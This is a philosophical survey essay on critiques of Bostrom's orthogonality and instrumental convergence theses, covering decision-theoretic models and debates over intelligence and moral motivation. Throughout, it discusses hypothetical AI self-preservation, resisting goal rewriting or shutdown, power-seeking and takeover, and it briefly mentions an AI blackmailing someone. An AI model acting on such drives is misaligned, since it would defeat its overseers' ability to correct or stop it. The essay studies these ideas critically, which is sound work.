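# Philosophical critiques of instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis

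## The two theses and what they must show

The orthogonality thesis concerns what artificial agents could want, and the instrumental convergence thesis concerns what they would do to get it. A well-known argument uses both to conclude that very capable AI would be dangerous by default, even if nobody gave it a malicious aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and stated both theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Other philosophers have since disputed each thesis, as well as the inference from the two to catastrophe.

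Both theses depend on a distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help to achieve a final goal. A person who saves up to see the northern lights wants the money instrumentally, while seeing the lights may be a final goal.

### Bostrom's two theses

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could, in principle, have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The name comes from a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. So a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, might have calculating the decimals of pi or making paperclips as its only final goal. There are small exceptions, such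 as a system with very little intelligence, which may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, or an intelligent system with an urgent desire to become unintelligent, which may not stay intelligent for long.

One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is worth wanting. David Hume held that belief never moves anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, insight alone would not give a machine better goals. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, a system could be a superb planner while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Perhaps it is, but the man could still plan flawlessly,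 and planning ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do.

All this concerns what is possible. It leaves open which goals the systems people actually build are likely to have.

If a superintelligence could want almost anything, predicting its behaviour looks hopeless. The instrumental convergence thesis is Bostrom's partial way out. Certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and so, he infers, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list has five entries:

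- Self-preservation: an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by still being around.
- Goal preservation: a paperclip maker that lets someone rewrite its goal will probably make fewer paperclips later, so it has a reason now to resist.
- Cognitive enhancement: a better reasoner makes better decisions about almost anything.
- Better technology: the same inputs yield more of whatever the agent wants.
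- Resources: matter, energy and computing time feed nearly any project.

Bostrom qualifies these claims. An agent with reliable advisers may have little need for more knowledge of its own, and an agent might change its own final goal to make a promise credible to others. A later paper, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, rejects goal preservation altogether, arguing that dropping a goal does not involve neglecting a means to any goal the agent has.

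The idea of instrumental convergence predates the term. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced systems of any design would have "drives" to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom objected to the word "drive" because people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return but no drive to do it. More recent writers tend to speak of power. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that many if not all of the items on such lists are forms of power.

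### From the theses to catastrophe

The orthogonality thesis implies that a machine won't necessarily grow kinder as it grows more intelligent. The convergence thesis then explains why it would have a motive to harm people. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. More hardware would let it calculate more decimals. Humans might switch it off, and they are also made of matter it could use. It may cooperate with them as long as that yields more decimals, but it will stop once it expects to gain more by destroying them. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose goal involves paperclips or grains of sand.

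Bostrom concluded in *Superintelligence* (2014) that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe", meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People usually quote the claim in this form, but J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that the book hedges it and only outlines an argument for it. Critics have therefore had to reconstruct the argument. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in their summary of *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, build it from the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligence is possible and would escape human control.

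Tarsney begins from convergence and asks what other premises are needed to argue that AI endangers humanity. The first is that developers could not be very confident, before releasing an agent, that they had trained out its tendency to seek power. Orthogonality supports this premise because it means developers can't rely on an agent's intelligence to guarantee good goals. The difficulty of alignment, which is the task of getting a system to want what its makers intend, supports it too. The second premise is that a superhuman agent that valued power would put humanity in grave danger. Tarsney defends only the claim about convergence, and only in part, and is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

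### Expected utility

Bostrom's statements are informal. Both defenders and critics of convergence have used decision theory, particularly expected utility, to test them. A utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a paperclip-making machine can keep running its current factory, for a guaranteed utility of 60, or try to seize a second one. If the attempt succeeds, the utility is 100; if it fails, the owners shut the machine down and the utility is 0. With a 70% chance of success, the attempt has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, so a machine that maximises expected utility will try it. With a 50% chance, the expected utility is 50, so the same machine, with the same goal, will keep running its current factory instead.

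The formal work on both sides assumes agents who maximise expected utility. Tarsney calls this a substantive though standard assumption, and notes that it leaves open how the agent ranks outcomes. A popular defence of it is that an agent that did not maximise expected utility would accept a series of trades that left it worse off for certain, so designers and competition would weed out such agents. Tarsney and Adam Bales (2025) are both sceptical. David Thorstad (2026) mentions Bales's doubt in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* but sets it aside. Bales argues that full immunity to such trades takes a lot of computation and protects only against an unusual kind of swindler. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive in competitive markets. Bales also observes that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function,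 so we can't predict anything from the assumption until we say what the utilities are like.

If Bales is right, the evidence on both sides is weaker. We would learn less about real AI systems from theorems in favour of convergence, and also from Gallow's results about what a rational agent with random desires would choose.

### Having power, seeking it, and seeking all of it

In defining convergence, Bostrom infers what an agent will probably do from what would help it. Thorstad distinguishes Goal Realization, the claim that having certain things, such as power, would help most agents achieve their goals, from Goal Pursuit, the stronger claim that most intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Gallow makes the same distinction in other terms and insists that only the claim about pursuit bears on how a superintelligence would behave.

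Goal Realization is fairly easy to establish, and on some definitions too easy. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends without incurring costs, power is useful by definition. Gallow remarks that cost-free birthday candles are useful in that sense too, yet nobody expects superintelligent robots to wield them.

Goal Pursuit does not follow from the usefulness of a means. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather keep the time it would take and would probably fail anyway. Money would help Thorstad too, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The time required and the odds of success would matter even to an agent with a single goal, whereas Thorstad's reason for not robbing a bank depends on having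 several goals, some of which forbid it.

A defender of the catastrophe argument can fairly reply that Thorstad's scruples are human and that, given orthogonality, we can't assume a machine would share them. But we also can't assume it would have no scruples. The bank example shows that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful.

Even Goal Pursuit is too weak to support the argument for catastrophe, because it doesn't specify how much power the agents would pursue. Thorstad is happy to receive a monthly salary, but few people would rob a bank for money, and far fewer would want permanent control over humanity even if it were offered to them. He therefore adds Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue such goals to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The argument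 depends on this strongest claim, and he holds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power establish it.

Some people have tried to close the gap by pointing out that the examples involve humans. Becoming a billionaire would take Gallow decades of his life, whereas a superintelligence might acquire resources, technology and better reasoning very easily. In an extreme case Bostrom describes, an agent that can build a self-copying spacecraft could launch just one and eventually gain the resources of a large part of the observable universe, so even a marginal benefit from those resources would justify the launch.

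Gallow answers that a cost is something you don't want, so assuming that costs are low for a superintelligence means assuming something about its desires. Anyone who accepts orthogonality should be wary of doing that without evidence. This is right about the meaning of "cost", and it covers an agent that simply dislikes launching spacecraft. It seems to me less convincing about time and materials, since a better engineer uses less of both per factory, whatever it wants. But greater skill also makes it faster to pursue the goal directly. In Gallow's example, a superintelligence's only aim is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, and hoarding resources first would delay the milk, however efficiently it was done.

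### What it is to promote a goal

Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), questions an earlier step in Bostrom's argument. Almost everyone agrees that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. The argument also requires that acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes a superintelligence's goals, almost whatever they are. That sounds plausible, but it depends on what "promote" means.

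On probability-based accounts, an act promotes a goal when it makes success more likely than some baseline, but choosing that baseline is difficult. One candidate is the chance of success just before the act. Sharadin tests it on an academic named Artie, who has an 88% chance of publishing regularly, a 10% chance of publishing sporadically and a 2% chance of never publishing. His chance of tenure would be 95% if he published regularly, 75% if he published sporadically and 0.1% if he never published, so before he settles on a course his overall chance is about 91%. By this baseline, publishing sporadically works against his getting tenure, because it lowers his chance to 75%. That is absurd, since he would have almost no chance if he published nothing.

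Sharadin concludes that promotion is always comparative. One act rather than another promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than the other act would. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none does promote nearly any goal, so nearly any agent has a reason to do it. But that reason is dangerous only when those are the agent's only two options, and we could prevent such choices by making moderate resources easy to get. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be dangerous in many more situations, but it is false that doing so promotes nearly any goal. For example, a million dollars would be no more useful to Sharadin than one dollar if he wanted to buy a stick of gum right now, and it would be a hindrance if he wanted to be middle class.

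Fit-based accounts define promotion by how closely the world matches a goal, rather than by probability. If someone wants to count all the sand on a beach, each grain counted promotes that goal. Acquiring more energy and machines without counting more grains does not, because resources improve the match only if having them is part of the goal. Sharadin therefore finds that neither probability-based nor fit-based accounts support dangerous convergence.

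Sharadin's own earlier work shows why the fit-based half of this case is weak. *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit* (2019), which he wrote with Finnur Dellsén, considers someone who wants $100 and spends a dollar on a lottery ticket. If the ticket will probably lose, the closest world in which she buys it is one where she is a dollar further from her goal. Judged by fit alone, the purchase sets her back, even though it gives her a chance of winning. If fit alone can't count a lottery ticket as a means to money, it can't be expected to count a factory as a means to paperclips. Sharadin and Dellsén therefore proposed using *expected* fit, which weights how well each possible outcome fits the desire by that outcome's probability given the act, and adds up the results. The total is then compared with the total for the alternative act. This is expected utility with fit in place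 of utility. On this account, resources can promote a goal whenever they make better outcomes more likely, and promotion can come in degrees.

The comparative half is stronger, but Bostrom had anticipated cases like the gum one. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can make them and then use further resources to check the count repeatedly, with each check slightly raising the probability that there really are 32. It would never stop unless something else it could do had a higher expected utility. So extreme resources may be slightly better than moderate ones even for a modest goal, at least where there is no deadline like Sharadin's "right now". But other options can easily outweigh such small gains, and Sharadin, who leaves the weight of reasons aside in this paper, thinks that any such reasons are probably very weak.

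Some goals, such as calculating the decimals of pi, are open-ended, so no amount of hardware is ever enough. Sharadin allows that a superintelligence with such a goal could be frightening if pursuing extreme resources really did promote it. He doubts that it generally would, because extreme resources are harder to pursue than moderate ones and the attempt can fail in worse ways. This is the billionaire's problem again, and its seriousness depends on how capable the agent is and who opposes it. He adds that nobody has shown that most of the goals a superintelligence might have are open-ended. Bostrom's definition requires only "a wide range" of goals, and open-ended ones may well satisfy it. But calling catastrophe the default outcome requires some reason to expect that the system people actually build will have an open-ended goal, and no account of promotion can provide that reason.

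## Whether both premises mean the same by "intelligence"

The word "intelligence" raises a problem like the one Sharadin found in "promote". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the argument for catastrophe in two premises. Premise 1 is that superintelligence could realistically arrive and would escape human control, and premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis. Together they are supposed to show that superintelligence would pose an existential risk.

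Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true on some reading of "intelligence", but that no single reading makes both true.

Premise 1 is about systems that far exceed human performance in virtually every domain. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence and take it to include the ability to reflect on one's goals. Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the argument is invalid.

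Replying that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind doesn't help, because orthogonality would then hold for only that part of the system's intelligence, and the rest might still steer it away from bad goals. So the argument needs one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, and Müller and Cannon try each in turn.

### General intelligence in both premises

People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone whose upbringing left them with the single aim of counting grains of sand could come to find it pointless and stop. Müller and Cannon ask what would prevent a system that greatly exceeds humans from doing the same. A defender of orthogonality might say that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, or wouldn't, or would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon say all four answers conflict with the fact that humans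 sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision.

But that fact only shows that reflection *can* change a goal. Premise 2 is false only if reflection reliably changes bad goals. When Cannon presented the argument on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, and Adolf Hitler both had general intelligence and kept their very different goals long enough to act on them.

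### Instrumental intelligence in both premises

The other repair has to explain how a purely instrumental system could become dangerous. AlphaGo and AlphaZero already play board games at a superhuman level and threaten nobody. A chess program optimises its moves but has no information about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon take from Omohundro a scenario in which a computer with the goal of maximising its chess performance works out that it needs more computing power, electricity and its own survival, and may conclude that killing all humans is the safest course. To reach that conclusion, it has to stop treating chess as a matter of moves on a board. Müller and Cannon call this moving between "frames", a frame being roughly what counts as relevant to a problem. They argue that a system that can do this looks generally intelligent again, and it seems arbitrary to suppose that it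 would consider its power supply but never whether its goal is worth having.

They illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle in order to win the war. The example shows that some problem-solving involves redefining the problem, but the general's final goal never changes. She gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, so she is flexible only about means. A general who asked whether the war was worth fighting would have illustrated the difference better.

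Müller and Cannon's second illustration is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. They say that, according to the argument for catastrophe, this system can think that it would win if it robbed a bank and bribed its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that it should kill all humans for the same reason. But it supposedly can't think that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that stabbing someone hurts them and should therefore be avoided, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

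The second list includes the fact that stabbing hurts people, which any system able to plan around humans would know. It also includes consistent goals, which might well help a system to win. The remaining items are judgements about what to care about, and here the line isn't arbitrary in the way Müller and Cannon suggest. The power supply is relevant to winning at Go, whereas a promise is relevant only if breaking it would affect the game.

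A LessWrong reader illustrated this by asking people to imagine that everyone they love is in a secret prison, while they are in a simulation full of unconscious characters. Everybody goes free if white wins a certain game of Go, but faces torture forever if black wins. Most of us would then bribe the simulated opponent without worrying about honour. We would still understand the word "honour", but it would not affect what we wanted.

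### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He begins with the four answers that Müller and Cannon reject.

He rejects the first himself, since a superintelligence that couldn't reflect on its goals would lack an ability humans have. He also rejects the last, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve, so it can't adopt a new goal and fail to act on it. The remaining possibilities are that a superintelligence might not reflect on its final goals much, or that it might reflect on them and keep them anyway. It would certainly think about its instrumental goals, but how often it would also reflect on its final ones is an open question, and the answer may depend on its design.

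Häggström puts most weight on this last possibility, for the same reason that Bostrom lists goal preservation as a convergent instrumental goal. A paperclip maximiser that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal needs some criterion for "better". It still has its old goal, so it will judge by how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and will nearly always keep the old one.

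Häggström imagines an exception, in which a stronger AI captures the paperclip maximiser and offers it a choice. If the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, the captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

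All this reasoning serves a goal, and Häggström can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. He therefore treats all intelligence as instrumental, which removes the ambiguity. He also distinguishes two senses in which a thought might be accessible to AlphaGo+++. The system can certainly consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, but it might not conclude that it does, because greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false whenever killing all humans leaves the number of wins unchanged.

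Müller and Cannon disagreed with their LessWrong critics mainly over much the same distinction. They interpreted the orthogonality thesis to mean that an agent can't even consider whether a world full of pleasure is better than one full of pain. Their critics answered that the thesis is only about what motivates agents, not what they can consider. Bostrom's wording supports the critics, since it pairs intelligence with final goals and doesn't mention beliefs.

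Häggström's reply has a weak point, which he acknowledges. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems matter more and switch goals. Häggström answered that a system that did so never had the goal of maximising paperclips, but had a more complicated one, roughly to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer defends the theory by definition and leaves open which kind of goal a real system would have.

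### By what standard an agent could judge its goals

Being able to think about a goal doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to change it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals, but being free to drop a goal doesn't give an agent a reason to adopt a better one.

Humans usually have such a reason because they want many things. Müller and Cannon themselves observe that we often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another. For example, an adult who lets a child win at chess cares about the child's enjoyment as well as the game. An AI with several goals could likewise revise one in light of the others, but the result would depend on what the others were. A LessWrong reader noted that a parent might equally decide that the child should learn how hard the world is, and play to win.

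Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, considers the objection that people revise their final goals. One of his replies is that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and that nobody reasons their way out of those. This is plausible, since a hunger striker overrides the drive to eat but still feels hungry. But it implies that most of what people call their goals are instrumental, including many of their moral commitments. His other, safer reply is that humans and AI systems are very different, so intelligence might constrain final goals in one but not the other.

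Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might rescue the argument for catastrophe. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so reflection can't reveal a better one. This would preserve orthogonality even for general intelligence. They object that someone who believed this could call human extinction a risk only "in my ethics", and couldn't discuss it with anyone who welcomed extinction. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is sceptical of objective morality but still argues about ethics almost daily. People also don't need an objective morality to call the possible death of everyone they care about a risk.

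The second assumption is that a system might see what is right without being motivated to do it. Müller and Cannon reply that this assumption needs a separate defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. They also ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. But a system can lack moral motivation and still pursue other goals, such as making paperclips. Dung argues that the orthogonality thesis always allowed for such a superintelligence, which might write excellent ethics papers and not care about their conclusions.

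### Whether moral truths would move a machine

If moral realism is true, there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants, and these would give an agent a standard independent of its own goals. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, which will include true moral beliefs if there are moral facts. Because believing that something is wrong provides both a good reason and a motive not to do it, the paper concludes that a superintelligence will probably have final goals that fit the moral truth. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly holds that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing on them.

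The comparison with mathematics gives much stronger support to the claim that an intelligent agent would learn moral truths than to the claim that it would act on them. A machine can prove a theorem without changing what it wants. Häggström therefore says that the realist needs three claims: that moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them compels it to act on them. He calls the three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and concedes that, if they are all true, most of his own reasoning fails.

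Philosophers are divided on two of the three claims. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some reason or motivation to do it. So at most 41% can hold both views, and Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism. Many internalists accept only a weaker version, on which the motivation can be overridden or is guaranteed only in, for example, psychologically normal people.

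Dung argues that even the strong version of internalism wouldn't protect us. Philosophers have long discussed the amoralist, who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such people exist but deny that they are making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because they don't fully grasp the concepts. Likewise, if a superintelligence told us that killing is wrong and then turned us into paperclips, strong internalism would imply only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

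A realist might answer that a system without moral concepts would not be superintelligent, since a superintelligence by definition surpasses humans in virtually every domain. Even if that is right, a system with that one gap could still be much better than us at engineering and strategy, which would be enough to make it dangerous.

A moral superintelligence would not necessarily spare humanity either. Häggström notes that if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, it might require turning all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom considered a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to maximise pleasure.

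### Possible and likely

The argument from moral realism may still succeed against a stronger version of orthogonality. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* claims only that superintelligent agents are *likely* to be moral, and grants that the argument doesn't refute the weak claim that a competent paperclip maximiser is possible.

Evidence for the weak claim is easily mistaken for evidence for a much stronger one. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks us to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of them. This is good evidence that intelligence can serve any tractable goal, but it doesn't show how often engineers trying to build a useful assistant would produce a paperclip maximiser instead. A commenter on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* calls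 the thesis obviously true in principle but its practical version obviously false, because some combinations of intelligence and goal are much easier to build than others.

Häggström's defence mostly supports the weaker claim. He reasons that we can't be certain of the Tall Order, so the probability of catastrophe is above zero, and that any nonzero probability counts as a risk. This supports the conclusion as Müller and Cannon phrased it, but is far from showing that catastrophe is the default outcome. Häggström puts the risk from AI over the next century at around 10%, for reasons he gives elsewhere.

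He also suggests a way to think about the cases in between. Suppose an AI's goals change as it reflects, until they settle. If orthogonality holds, they could settle almost anywhere, whereas the Tall Order allows only one end point. There might instead be a moderate number of stable end points, some good for us and some terrible, in which case designers would have to give the system initial goals that lead to a good one. On LessWrong, Müller and Cannon said they assumed that the results of reflection would not be random. A critic replied that non-random reflection could still lead to the view that humans are evil slaveholders.

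Evidence that intelligence and good values develop together would make an immoral superintelligence seem less likely. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Dung again replies that moral ability is different from moral motivation. This distinction is enough to defend the possibility of an immoral superintelligence, but such a system could still be rare if the ability and the motivation usually develop together.

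Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a broader argument of this kind. He argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both served survival. A bitter taste, for example, is both unpleasant and a prediction that the food may be poisonous. Agents also need values to decide what deserves attention, because there are too many possibilities to consider them all. Even a chess game with about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences. He therefore calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic in practice, while describing the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what could happen in theory.

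So his argument mainly concerns which systems are likely. It would rule out a single-minded superintelligence only if the filter had to contain values like ours, and he doesn't show that. An agent that wanted only paperclips could learn shortcuts for finding whatever is relevant to paperclips. Heylighen also argues that language models absorb human values from their training text, so that a harmful plan would be too implausible for them to produce. Yet he allows that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the boss. He expects guardrails to prevent this, but developers have to add those because they don't come with intelligence.

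## What a rational agent with random desires would choose

If the convergence thesis is right, we could predict some of a superintelligence's choices without knowing its goals. Gallow tests this with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, who always maximises expected utility and whose final goals, which he calls intrinsic desires, are random. He has doubts about this set-up, because a superintelligence might have no desires at all, and training it for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task. He grants the assumptions anyway, to see whether they are enough to support the argument for expecting catastrophe.

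### Drawing desires at random

In Gallow's model, a "world" is a way everything could turn out, as far as Sia knows. Her desires give each world a utility, so drawing them at random means drawing a number for every world. Gallow sets three conditions on the draw:

- Equal expected value: before learning anything about Sia, we expect every world to satisfy her to the same degree.
- Symmetry: a world is as likely to exceed that expected degree by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
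- Independence: learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

The conditions are meant to represent the ignorance about an agent's desires that it seems we should have if the orthogonality thesis is true. Tarsney instead represents this ignorance by treating outcomes as interchangeable, without requiring independence.

Gallow also has to decide how much detail a world includes. In a small-world decision, two different acts can lead to the same world. In a grand-world decision they can't, because each world includes the act Sia chose, and so she can care about the act itself. Gallow uses grand worlds because real agents face grand-world decisions. For example, if Sia mainly wants to calculate pi, she might prefer not to interrupt her work to turn humans into hardware, and a small-world model could leave out that preference.

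This choice affects the results. Suppose Sia can either bring about any world she likes for certain or do something whose result she can't predict. In the small-world version, the unpredictable act is never better than all the others, because it is only a gamble on worlds she could have picked directly. In the grand-world version, she might enjoy the surprise, which could make the unpredictable act her best choice. For any act in any grand-world decision, infinitely many possible desires would make it her single best choice.

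### One-off choices

Gallow's test for convergence is deliberately weak. Sia has a "bias" towards an act if her chance of choosing it from *n* acts is more than 1/*n*. With a hundred acts, a 2% chance would count as a bias. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because they like round numbers, but they are very unlikely to pick either.

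When there are only two acts, random desires are just as likely to make Sia prefer the first as the second, whatever the acts are. This follows from symmetry and independence, because for any desires that favour the first act, there are equally probable mirror-image desires that favour the second.

With three or more acts, some can have an advantage. Gallow also assumes here that the numbers for all worlds come from the same normal distribution, or bell curve. Sia is then more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, because an act's expected utility is an average, and averaging tends to cancel out extremes. The spread, or standard deviation, of an act's expected utility across Sia's possible desires is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of the worlds.

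Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, another leads to either of two worlds with equal probability, and a third leads to any of four.

| Act | Relative spread of expected utility | Chance that Sia chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| One world for certain | √(1²) = 1 | 38% |
| Two equally likely worlds | √(2 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 | 33% |
| Four equally likely worlds | √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5 | 29% |

These percentages match those in Gallow's illustration. The certain act is most often the best because its expected utility is more often extreme. For the same reason, it has a 38% chance of being the worst of the three.

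The bias is also limited, because no act in a one-off decision can have more than a 50% chance of being chosen. Sia chooses an act only if she prefers it to every alternative, and she has just a 50% chance of preferring it to any given alternative. So the bias towards leaving less to chance can't give a single act "better than even odds", though Gallow sometimes describes all his biases that way.

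In a grand-world decision with *n* acts, Sia also has at least a 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup> chance of choosing any given act, which is 25% with three acts and about one in a million with 21. This minimum applies even to terrible acts. If one of four acts would wipe out humanity, Sia has at least a 12.5% chance of choosing it. Gallow's results challenge the claim that rationality would push a superintelligence with random desires towards catastrophe in particular, but they don't suggest that it would be safe.

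Whether a bias against leaving things to chance makes catastrophe more likely depends on which acts leave less to chance. Gallow sees no reason to think the items on Bostrom's list generally do. Sia may not know what she would choose after improving her own mind, so the bias could count against cognitive enhancement. If she is highly disruptive, the future may be harder to predict with her alive than with her dead. A world without humans might be more predictable, but the outcome of trying to eliminate them would depend on how they responded, so the attempt could leave a great deal to chance.

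### Choices that lead to further choices

Resources and technology are mostly useful for what they let an agent do later, so one-off decisions are less likely to reveal instrumental convergence. Gallow therefore also considers sequences of choices. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make them. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what her later self will do and plans around it. A "resolute" chooser picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a later step no longer maximises expected utility. An agent who can bind her later self, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, will behave like a resolute chooser.

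Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. If she cares only about the prize, she never has a reason to change. Either she already prefers *a* and changing makes no difference, or she prefers *b* and changing would keep her from getting it.

In the grand-world version, she can also care about whether her desires change. There are now four worlds, because she can keep or change her desires and get *a* or *b*. She can't reach the world where she changes her desires and gets *b*, so she has only one world available if she changes them, but can get the better of two if she keeps them. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. We can be more exact if the numbers for the worlds are independent and come from the same distribution. The chance is then 2/3, because each of the three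 reachable worlds is equally likely to be her favourite and she keeps her desires in two of them.

This bias has exceptions. For example, Sia might want only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button would make her want only to press the other. To go on wanting to press the left button, she would have to keep pressing the right one, which would not satisfy that desire. A bias against changing desires also differs from a bias towards survival, since an agent who dies has not changed her desires.

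Gallow finds another bias, towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose a different prize is available on each of ten days. Each day, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If her desires for the ten resulting worlds are independent and come from the same distribution, the first prize has a 1/10 chance of being her favourite, so she has a 9/10 chance of waiting on the first day. The chance is the same for a resolute Sia, who chooses among ten plans, nine of which begin with waiting, and for a sophisticated Sia, who compares the first prize with the best of the other nine.

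Keeping options open can mean risking death, even though it sounds like acquiring power and staying alive is normally a way to do it. Gallow illustrates this with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans involve pulling the trigger at least once, so a resolute Sia who is equally likely to adopt any plan will probably play. If the game allows up to nine pulls, she has ten plans and a 90% chance of pulling the trigger at least once. Averaged over the ten plans, her chance of dying is about 50%.

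The example shows that a bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards survival. But it depends on an unusual feature of the game, that the safe option leaves Sia alive with nothing further to decide. Living agents normally have more choices ahead of them than dead ones, so the bias may favour survival in many ordinary situations, though not in all.

### Whether the model can represent resources

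Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that the biases he finds don't by themselves make catastrophe the default outcome. He does not conclude that advanced AI is safe. He thinks understanding the danger requires empirical work on what future systems will want, if they want anything.

"Mostly false" is stronger than Gallow's results support. He shows that, for most items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which Sia, given random desires, is no more likely to pursue them than not. But Bostrom claimed only that they are useful in a wide range of situations, which allows for exceptions. To show that the exceptions are typical, Gallow would need to say how likely Sia is to face each kind of decision, and he says he knows of no natural way to do so. Tarsney accordingly reads the paper as finding a lack of support for convergence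 on power, rather than as a comprehensive case against it.

When Gallow posted a draft on LessWrong, one reader objected that his models contain no acts resembling the ones on Bostrom's list. The reader proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, which an agent can edit over a million steps. The agent could make small edits throughout, or first improve its technology so that every later edit is larger. The reader argued that improving the technology first would better serve the vast majority of goals.

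Gallow replied that he was trying to prove things about every decision, not to model a particular one. For any two complete plans, a resolute Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. In the reader's case, she would have some bias towards seeking power, because more plans begin that way, and some bias against it, because those plans are less predictable. He didn't know which bias would be stronger.

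The reader correctly answered that the test should be how often the best plan begins by improving technology, not how two complete plans compare. The best plan could almost always begin that way even if Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. In Gallow's own game with the prizes, for example, Sia is as likely to prefer the first prize as any other single prize, yet she has a 90% chance of waiting.

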